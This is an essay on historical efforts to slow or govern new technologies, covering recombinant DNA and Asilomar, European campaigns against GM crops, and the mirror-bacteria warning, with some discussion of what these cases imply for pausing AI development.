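*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first alarm to the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a course taught by Robert Pollack that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. Pollack urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Mertz and Ronald Davis then showed how easily pieces of DNA cut with the enzyme EcoRI stick together. By June 1972 Mertz had spliced molecules that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed them in a steriliser.

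Their restraint delayed gene cloning by about nine months. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned bacterial genes using Mertz and Davis's discovery. Later that year they cloned frog DNA with another of Berg's students, and Berg learned of this only afterwards. The method had become so easy that Berg's laboratory was replaceable, in the sense used earlier. Only an agreement among all the laboratories could have delayed the work longer.

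### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Boyer announced the first result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the academy to set up a committee that could recommend guidelines. Baltimore (2022), a virologist who helped organise what followed, writes that the academy was slow to respond. Berg telephoned a few people and formed a committee, which the academy later made official.

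Eleven scientists signed the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which *Science* printed on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that worthwhile research would have to wait.

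They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, a much wider class of work. Three of the signatories had already done such work with fruit-fly DNA, and the letter cites their unpublished results, so the pause did not cover some of their own research.

### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested the pause, but every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study on what people working on AI safety might learn from the episode, reaches the same conclusion. Her source on this point is Berg, who had an interest in saying so, though a breach would have been hard to hide in such a small field.

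The field's small size probably helped in another way. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus was easier to reach among so few people, before competition and commercial pressure grew. The pause was also short. The signatories asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so researchers could expect a decision within months, and it was held seven months after the letter. They also said the pause would last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there was an adequate way to stop the molecules spreading.

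Most of the laboratories depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But the NIH did not enforce the pause, so its money probably mattered more for the later rules. Fear of outside control influenced scientists from the start, and many preferred to restrict their own work before a legislature did.

The committee's request was modest. According to the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, on whose history Grace draws, the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. In 1971 the Australian Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet had asked for much more, a worldwide halt to experiments on the genetics of potentially dangerous bacteria and viruses, but the research continued. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) describes his speech, which he gave at a congress of more than 1,000 participants.

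### Asilomar and the matching of precautions to risk

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. The National Library of Medicine counts 150 scientists and 16 journalists, while Time's *Doomsday* counts 134 scientists. Several lawyers also attended, and on the last evening one of them, Roger Dworkin, explained the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions might face if an experiment hurt somebody. According to Grace, this frightened the audience into producing some recommendations the next day.

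The organisers had expected no consensus and meant to present the final statement as their own. Participants insisted on voting on the statement and approved it overwhelmingly. Cohen voted against it, as did James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. Boyer later called the conference a nightmare. Cohen said that people with contrary opinions had been afraid to voice them, so the vote may overstate how much the participants agreed.

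*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the research resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment.

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
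| Low | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure and weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work that might make a microbe more harmful |

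They wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous microbes. They also ruled out growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The main new idea was to weaken the bacteria so that an escaped cell would die. The NIH built this into the guidelines it released on 23 June 1976. It graded laboratories from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers), and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, biologists had to alter the strain so that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal feeding tests to confirm this.

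A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spilled a millilitre of an EK2 strain, about ten cells would survive. If a ten-litre tank burst, about 100,000 would, which helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar worried about volume. Grading bacteria as well as laboratories gave researchers a reason to develop safer strains, which could reduce the need for expensive buildings.

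The NIH's rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of its *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. At first they applied only to research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but companies remained free to ignore them.

### Cambridge demands a say

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a genetic research laboratory with a raised level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. Residents outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", according to Cambridge Day. Scientists testified on both sides. When asked whether the risk was zero, they answered in probabilities, which did little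 to reassure anyone.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to *Current Opinion*, published by the activist scientists' group Science for the People. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and appointed seven residents to study the question. They included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides much as a jury would, and in December unanimously recommended that the work go ahead.

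The council accepted their advice on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none, after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. Councillor Barbara Ackerman said the city could not stop the research, because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It also required EK2 bacteria in every P3 laboratory, banned anything more hazardous, and set a fine of $200 a day. If the NIH relaxed its requirements for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change.

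Congress also considered several bills, but none passed. Eight other cities and two states adopted laws of their own.

### The rules loosen

By December 1978, NIH director Fredrickson had struggled for months to revise the guidelines. He recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that on 16 December the American health secretary received a telegram in mock Latin, purportedly from the Vatican, announcing a new set of rules. The revised guidelines, released in January 1979, greatly eased the requirements for work with the K-12 strain. The NIH eased them again in January 1980, when about 80% of studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service.

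By then biologists had made many recombinant organisms without a serious accident. They had also learned that genes in higher organisms contain stretches, called introns, which a cell must cut out of the working copy of the gene before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so an animal gene that got into *E. coli* by accident was unlikely to work there. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

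The pause lasted seven months, and the strictest federal rules lasted about two and a half years. A determinist would expect restrictions to be roughly this brief for a technique with no good substitute. The system for grading laboratories has lasted much longer, and biologists all over the world still sort their work into biosafety levels.

### Safer, and at what price?

Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe to begin with, which weakens the view of Asilomar's admirers that a few scientists made a promising technology safer while giving up little. Biologists have since learned that bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. Grace concludes that the precautions probably averted no disaster, because there was hardly any danger, and finds that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975.

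She also asks what the precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape from a laboratory once a month and better procedures halve the rate. That halves the harm if each escape gives a few people a stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria would also have helped less than their designers thought, because they were hardier than they seemed.

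The clearest gain was better protection against hazards that predated gene splicing. Many of the people entering the field were biochemists who had never learned to handle microbes. After an earlier Asilomar meeting on safety, in January 1973, Berg had his laboratory staff's blood tested and found that all of them had been exposed to SV40, though none had fallen ill. Berg and the geneticist George Church both name better laboratory practice as one of the most important results of the 1975 conference. That improvement would have been worthwhile whether or not gene splicing was dangerous.

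The problems went beyond a seven-month delay. The pause may have held everywhere, but some researchers broke the guidelines that followed. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team kept working with the clones for a while after discovering the breach and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that not knowing the rules was almost fashionable among the young scientists there.

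The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial gene. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and an artificial gene contained none. Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in 1978. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said that the controversy had changed the plan. The safety rules thus influenced how genetic engineers made their first important medicine and probably, without anyone at Asilomar intending it, which company succeeded first.

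### The case that Asilomar kept the public out

Critics argue that a small group of scientists defined the problem so narrowly that only they could solve it, and so cleared the way for faster development. David Baltimore opened the conference by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research. The planning committee considered inviting him but did not. Shortly before the meeting, a resident of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to ask Berg whether laboratories might soon produce human life. In a handwritten reply that Brandt found, Berg wrote that such matters were not the subject of the conference.

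The discussion also left out commercial interests, although a patent application on the cloning method was already pending. Cohen had sent Stanford a description of the method as an invention in June 1974, a month before the letter asking for a pause appeared with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the pause. Berg knew about the application by the time of the conference and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Most participants did not know about it. Stanford later argued that it could use its licences to make companies follow the NIH guidelines.

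Berg and Baltimore have responded to the criticism that the conference was too narrow in interviews with Grace. Both think it succeeded because they limited it to scientific questions, where evidence could bring people to agree. Berg added that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that the presence of journalists kept the meeting from looking secret. These are good reasons for leaving ethics and weapons out of a four-day meeting, but they don't explain who was supposed to take up those subjects afterwards. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) thinks the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, weakened the discussion. Baltimore told Grace that the alarm about engineered germs probably drew attention away from natural ones, which may make better weapons.

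Cambridge is a partial test of whether excluding the public distorted the rules. A board of seven laypeople with no stake in the research, advising a council that could ban it, accepted the scientists' rules with a few additions. This suggests that Asilomar's safety rules were also reasonable by outsiders' standards. The test doesn't cover patents or eugenics, because the board's task was to judge the danger to public health.

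The critics are right that the rules helped the technology to spread. Berg believed that scientists' openness had won them much public trust. The historian Susan Wright, whose work Brandt summarises, describes the years after 1975 as a shift from prevention to "dismantling controls". But Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that the precautions should start high and change as knowledge improved, so the loosening was consistent with their original proposal. In Cambridge, the biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory in 1983. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, says the established rules were part of the attraction, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Harvard and MIT must also have attracted companies. Berg credits the prospect of commercial products, more than the guidelines, with ending Congress's interest in a ban.

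Without Berg's committee, somebody else would probably have raised the alarm, since Pollack, Burnet and the participants in the Gordon Conference already had. But there might not have been a set of adjustable rules, written by people who knew the experiments and backed by the agency that funded them. Researchers might instead have faced a patchwork of local bans, or a federal law that Congress would have been slow to relax once the fears had faded. If so, the group's largest effect was to make genetic engineering arrive sooner and with less conflict, even though it had called for a moratorium.

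### Back at Asilomar in 2025

About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there. The organisers invited younger scientists, among them Kate Adamala, who had joined the 2024 warning on mirror bacteria, and this time they put biological weapons on the agenda. Over the following three months, participants drafted 27 separate appeals rather than a joint statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each appeal needed endorsement from 10% of attendees, or about 30 people.

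The wider agenda did not satisfy some campaigners and academics, who disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy in an open statement while it was under way. The headline of GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) gave their objection, that scientists must not regulate themselves. Some people close to the research had come to a similar view. One told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should not be the only ones with a say, and that another meeting like the first was hard to imagine because the tools had become so cheap and widespread.

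Participants discussed an example of this. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's release, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

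## Genetically modified crops in Europe: persuading shops instead of governments, 1996–2026

Genetically modified (GM) food reached British supermarkets in February 1996, when Safeway and Sainsbury's began selling paste made from GM tomatoes. The paste sold well, but within about three years the big British food retailers had promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand food, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new GM crops. The campaigners behind these changes had been lobbying governments since the 1980s, when most of the public had never heard of the technology and few politicians cared about it, but they made faster progress once they targeted the shops.

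### The tomato paste

Zeneca, the British company that developed the tomato, had blocked an enzyme that makes ripe tomatoes go mushy, so less fruit spoiled on the way to the factory and each tomato gave more paste. In Times Higher Education's *Unnaturally concerned*, a member of the government committee that approved it recalls that Zeneca sold paste instead of whole fruit so that nobody would worry about eating the DNA in the seeds.

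Every tin carried a clear label. According to IATP, an American farm-policy institute, shoppers got 21% more paste for the same price, making it about 17% cheaper by weight. In October 1996 a minister told Parliament that importers had brought in 900,000 cans (Hansard, 1996). By the spring of 1998 the paste had taken half the market at the two chains (The Independent, *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes*). Tesco had refused to stock it because it offered customers no extra benefit (Macau Daily Times, *This day in history*).

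Public opinion was mixed. In the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 33% of people in Britain, 46% in France and 51% in Greece opposed GM food in 1996. The timing of the GM tomato paste's launch was also somewhat lucky. Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work* notes that it went on sale when protests against a new road at Newbury were at their peak.

### Soya, beef and public opinion

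On 20 March 1996, a few weeks after the launch, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. The same government was now vouching for GM food, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification.

That autumn the first American GM soya beans arrived in Europe. Monsanto had altered them to survive its weedkiller glyphosate, which made weeding easier for farmers but did not benefit the people who ate the beans. They were much harder to avoid than the paste, because American exporters mixed them with ordinary beans and more than half of processed foods contained some soya. The EU did not require labels on food with GM soya or maize until 1 September 1998, according to a later answer in Hansard. Even shoppers who had willingly bought the labelled paste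 could reasonably object to unlabelled soya.

Greenpeace activists blocked ships carrying the beans. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and organic growers, consumer groups and some farmers' unions joined in. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, present the campaign as a small group of activists taking on an industry. Charlie Harrison's 2023 study *Go Mobilize?* looks at these protests for lessons for people worried about AI. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Some of the organisations were large, but the protests were small and theatrical. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over a Monsanto office.

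By 1999, opposition to GM food in the Eurobarometer survey had risen to 51% in Britain, 65% in France and 81% in Greece. It was still high in 2010, when 61% of people across the EU opposed GM food and 23% supported it.

The surveys can't separate the campaign's effect from that of other events between 1996 and 1999. These included BSE and the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Neither had anything to do with soya, but Dolly made newspapers more suspicious of genetics in general. Sentience Institute, which studied the case for what it might teach advocates of new foods, lists unrelated safety scares among the influences on opinion and suspects that the industry organised itself too slowly in Europe. The campaigners did not cause the scares, but they had an explanation and a target ready when the scares came.

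### The supermarkets withdraw

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, was the first to act, announcing in March 1998 that its own-label food would contain no GM ingredients from 1 May. It hoped to be known as the only big food retailer offering the choice. The day after the announcement, a government committee considered Zeneca's application to sell its GM tomatoes in cans. The British market for canned tomatoes was worth about £160 million a year.

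In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. The institute suspended him within days. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him publicly, and the story returned to the newspapers and dominated them for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the experiments that June and judged them too flawed to support his conclusions. *The Lancet* published part of the work anyway in October.

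Marks & Spencer removed GM food from its shelves in 1999, and by the end of April Sainsbury's, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé had announced their own withdrawals. Safeway and Sainsbury's did not reorder the tomato paste when their stock ran out, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

The consumer backlash probably began before Pusztai announced his findings, although GMWatch's *Not everyone's in favour of proper toxicological testing of GMOs* (2013) credits them with starting it. The supermarket chain Iceland acted five months before his broadcast, and several governments had banned individual GM crops in 1997. The affair probably hurried the larger chains into a decision that some were already considering. Either way, experiments that most specialists rejected helped produce a commercial policy that has lasted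 for decades.

### Why a worried minority was enough

Most shoppers did not have to refuse GM food for shops to drop it. A project for the European Commission concluded in 2008 that Europeans buy GM food when shops offer it. The campaign worked because of what retailers stood to gain and lose.

Suppose a supermarket makes £3 in profit from each customer's weekly shopping, and replacing GM soya with ordinary soya adds 1p to the cost of the goods in each basket. Switching costs the supermarket 1p per customer, while not switching costs it £3 for each customer who leaves. It should therefore switch if more than one customer in 300 would otherwise leave. If ordinary soya added 10p, the figure would be one in 30. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how few people a campaign needs when the substitute is cheap. Customers who don't care about GM food have no reason to leave when it disappears,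 so it hardly matters how many of them there are.

Worried customers also need another shop to switch to. While every chain sold food with GM soya, they could not credibly threaten to leave. Iceland's announcement gave them an alternative, and each later withdrawal made it riskier for the remaining chains to keep selling such food. Suppliers then had a reason to keep ordinary soya separate, which made it easier for the next retailer to switch. Buyers in Arthur's model, described earlier, face much the same kind of increasing returns.

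Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, argue that the growth of own-label food also made retailers more vulnerable to consumers' concerns. A shop can blame the manufacturer for a scandal over a branded biscuit, but a scandal over its own-label biscuits may lead shoppers to distrust everything else sold under its name.

Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Jos Bijman tested this idea by comparing countries. CropChoice reports that consumers in Britain, Switzerland, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had similar attitudes to GM food, but retailers reacted very differently. Bans were everywhere in Britain and Switzerland, where own-label food had a large share of the market, and absent in Japan, where its share was small. The strength of the bans was more closely related to own-label share than to public attitudes. This suggests that opinion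 alone didn't decide how shops reacted, though seven countries are too few to prove much, and Japan differs from Switzerland in many other ways.

Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compared the British and American movements and found that the British one effectively closed a national market while the American one had a negligible impact. They attribute the difference to how the two food industries were organised and what people in them believed about their customers. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, had already called industry structure a primary reason for the European success. If so, the same campaigners might have failed in a country with a differently organised food industry.

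### The halt on approvals

Some governments acted against GM crops before the supermarkets did. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM maize over the objections of most member states, and some of them responded with national bans. When retailers later withdrew GM products, sympathetic ministers could then point to this as proof that buyers did not want the crops. Green parties also sat in several of these governments.

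In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of member states' ministers, and 26 were enough to stop a proposal. The Commission chose not to approve crops without the ministers' support, though it could legally have done so and had in 1997. Tiberghien and Papic describe how this sort of institutional stalemate gave campaigners and small member states an opening. The campaign needed to win over only a few governments, and would probably have failed if it had needed all fifteen.

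The EU passed new labelling rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission ended a halt of about five years by approving a GM sweetcorn for import. During the halt, the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then the ruling made little difference to what shops sold. In 2015 the EU let member states forbid the growing of approved GM crops, and 19 of the 28 did so for all or part of their territory.

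Activists also made research more expensive by destroying trial plots. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and extra security for one wheat trial in Britain later cost £180,000.

Without the campaigners, BSE would still have damaged trust, and some governments would probably have demanded labels. But similar attitudes in Japan led to no retailer bans, and American shoppers went on eating GM soya, mostly without knowing it. Europeans would most likely have done the same, at least in processed food, with a label in small print. The campaign seems to have had a larger effect on what British shops sold than the other dissenters discussed so far had on their technologies, though a less dramatic one than the cancellation of an airliner.

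### Fields abroad and feed at home

By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, and Brazil and Argentina had also adopted GM soya on a vast scale. The EU had about 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it a single insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal. The campaign did not stop GM crops, but it changed where they spread and slowed the industry. Some of the largest companies cut back or sold their agricultural divisions.

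It did not keep GM crops out of Europe either. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM, and feeds nearly all of it to animals. Meat, milk and eggs from those animals do not need a GM label. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-operative stopped requiring their poultry suppliers to use non-GM feed, saying that it had become too hard to obtain. The decision fits the shops' incentives, since non-GM feed had become expensive and few customers would notice the difference.

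A determinist would have expected Europe to go on using the technology in animal feed, where it had no convenient substitute.

### Safety and forgone benefits

The main scientific bodies agree that the GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no sound evidence that the two differ in their risk to human health. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after funding 25 years of research on the subject.

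Estimates of what Europe has given up vary widely. Julian Park and colleagues calculated in 2011 that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they could grow GM crops wherever these gave an advantage. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that wider planting would cut emissions by the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 7.5% of the emissions from EU farming, partly because higher yields would mean less land was cleared elsewhere. Both groups assumed that yield gains measured in other places would also occur in Europe.

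The most serious charge, made by David King, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, is that Europe's hostility to GM crops leads to needless deaths from hunger in poorer countries. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused GM maize as food aid, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. It is hard to estimate how many deaths European hostility has caused, since poor countries had their own opponents of GM crops and their own reasons for caution.

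Campaigners reply that there have been too few long-term studies of people to justify such confidence, and that hunger comes more from poverty than from a lack of seed. They also object to things that a food-safety review does not settle, such as weedkiller use and the control of seed by a few companies. Their case is much weaker on food safety than on these other objections, which the same National Academies review partly supports. The review reported serious problems with weeds that glyphosate no longer kills, and found no clear sign that GM crops had made American yields rise any faster, though they did protect harvests from insects.

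### Gene-edited plants, 2018–2026

Plant breeders have since turned to gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants fell under the existing GM law. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 for a new regulation that changes the law (Royère-Koonings 2026, *EU Adopts NGT Law*). The new rules apply from 17 July 2028 (European Commission).

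The regulation divides the plants into two categories, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* explains. NGT-1 plants have only a few, limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants count as conventional, and food made from them needs no GM label. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the old GM rules, including risk assessment, labels and national bans on growing them. A plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce an insecticide cannot be NGT-1, however small the change. Organic farmers may not use either category.

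Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to EU law on GM organisms in three decades. The change does not benefit older GM crops such as Monsanto's soya. The campaign's effect on those crops has therefore lasted more than 25 years, but its influence on the newer techniques is weakening.

In September, eight GM-free companies and four farming associations asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation (taz's *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU*). Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues that counting altered DNA letters is a poor test of risk, because a small change can have a large effect. Slovakia has brought a separate case (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*).

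England wrote its own gene-editing rules after leaving the EU. In June 2026, the High Court found that ministers had failed to assess properly the effect of dropping labels and traceability (FarmingUK, *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling*, 2026). The case was due back in court in November to settle the remedy (Case, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, 2026). Whatever the remedy, the government will revoke England's rules in October 2029 and rely on the EU's instead, under an agreement with the EU, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026).

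Campaigners have also appealed to shops again. While the British government was consulting on its plans, Beyond GM and Slow Food in the UK organised a letter asking supermarkets to take a stand on gene-edited food (Organic Research Centre's *We call on supermarkets to show leadership on GMOs*). Persuading shops will be harder than in 1998 because, without labels on the food, worried shoppers cannot tell which shops sell it. But the EU will require labels on bags of NGT-1 seed and list the varieties in a public database, so a supermarket could still ban them in its contracts with growers.

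### What Harrison infers for AI

Harrison wanted to know whether protesters could bring about a US-led pause in AI development, so he spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of the GM protests and surveyed six historians. He had taken part in AI protests himself, and he thinks Europe regulated GM crops too heavily. He was encouraged that small protests had overcome a rich industry within a few years, without any disaster caused by the technology. But he also found that the campaigners owed much to allies in government, and in 2023 he could find no party in power that wanted a pause.

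He expects campaigns aimed at companies to work less well against AI, for three reasons. AI developers were not building their models for short-term profit, and OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022, so a fall in sales would not have stopped them. AI has so many uses that a boycott is impractical. And companies give many of their models away, so customers have little spending to withhold.

The first reason applies less as a developer comes to depend more on paying customers. The second is weaker than it looks, because soya was in more than half of processed foods and nobody organised a boycott of it. Campaigners instead pressed a handful of retailers, who could remove GM soya for everyone. Harrison's argument would be stronger if it started from those retailers. They neither made GM crops nor needed them, and they could buy a nearly identical ingredient for slightly more. A business that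 buys AI can switch suppliers, but it would still be using AI, and giving up AI altogether may cost far more than a penny a basket.

Stopping the sale of a technology also may not stop its development. British supermarkets could remove genetically modified food from their shelves, but American farmers kept planting the crops. A pause in AI development would have to bind the developers, including those with customers elsewhere. Harrison thinks company campaigns could still win narrower changes, and points to Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. But that pressure came from staff rather than customers, and staff would have been harder for Google to replace than a soya supplier is for a supermarket.

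## Mirror life: setting a norm before the technology exists, 2019–2026

Nobody has made a mirror organism, and most estimates put the first one at least ten years away. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had once hoped to make one, asked that nobody ever do so. They wanted to change what laboratories aim for and what funders pay for. Public opinion played little part, because few people outside synthetic biology (the attempt to build living things, or parts of them, to a chosen design) had heard of the idea, and most of the specialists who had heard of it found it exciting.

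### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property chemists call chirality. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but one will not fit where the other does. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and nobody knows why. Interactions between molecules in the body depend largely on shape, so the wrong form often has no effect. People can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

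In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Its chemistry would work as well as an ordinary bacterium's, because mirror enzymes would act on mirror food exactly as ordinary enzymes act on ordinary food. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse everything at once. *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) explains that a laboratory might make one by assembling mirror parts or by converting an ordinary bacterium piece by piece. Chemists can already make mirror amino acids, long strands of mirror DNA and some large mirror enzymes. They are still far from making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Nobody has yet built a living cell of either handedness from non-living parts.

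Ordinary sugar would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so the bacterium would find less to eat. But ammonium, phosphate, glycerol and many fatty acids have no handedness, and *E. coli* can live on such nutrients. A mirror bacterium would also escape much of what kills other bacteria. The most common cause of bacterial death is viruses called phages. They multiply by getting a cell to read their genes, which a mirror cell could not do. A single-celled predator might swallow a mirror bacterium but could not digest it.

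The bacterium would spread only if it divided faster than it died. Suppose scarce food lets it divide only once every four days. If cold, drought and competition kill 5% of the population each day, the population still doubles in about six days. If they kill more than about 16% a day, it dies out. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so biologists can disagree about the danger even when they agree about the chemistry.

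The threat to people comes from the way the immune system detects bacteria. Certain cells carry receptors for molecules that bacteria have in common, and nearly all of those molecules are chiral, so the receptors might not detect a mirror bacterium. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh who became one of the 38 authors, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies to almost any shape. But it usually makes them only after the receptors have detected an invader and other cells have cut up its proteins and displayed the pieces. The enzymes that cut the proteins work badly on mirror versions.

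Some defences do not depend on handedness, including the corrosive oxygen compounds that immune cells use on what they swallow. For guidance, Cooper and Sweere look at people born without one part of the detection system, and describe two types of inherited disorder that each kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more parts of the system than either disorder disables, though they would grow more slowly than ordinary germs. Two families of existing antibiotics should still work on them, but antibiotics often fail in patients whose immune systems do not help.

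### From a funded goal to a warning

The first warning had little effect. In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror protein, a group pointed out in *Science* that a mirror organism would be immune to attack from normal life. For years afterwards, people treated the same property as a safety feature. The geneticist George Church at first told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. Church and Ed Regis then suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a contained system for experiments, unable to affect other organisms (*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*).

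In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia choosing ambitious projects for the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, said everybody thought the idea was cool (Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026)). That year the NSF made two grants totalling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and to Yale. Their stated aim was to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025)). Chinese and European funders supported related work. Glass later noted that the workshop had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

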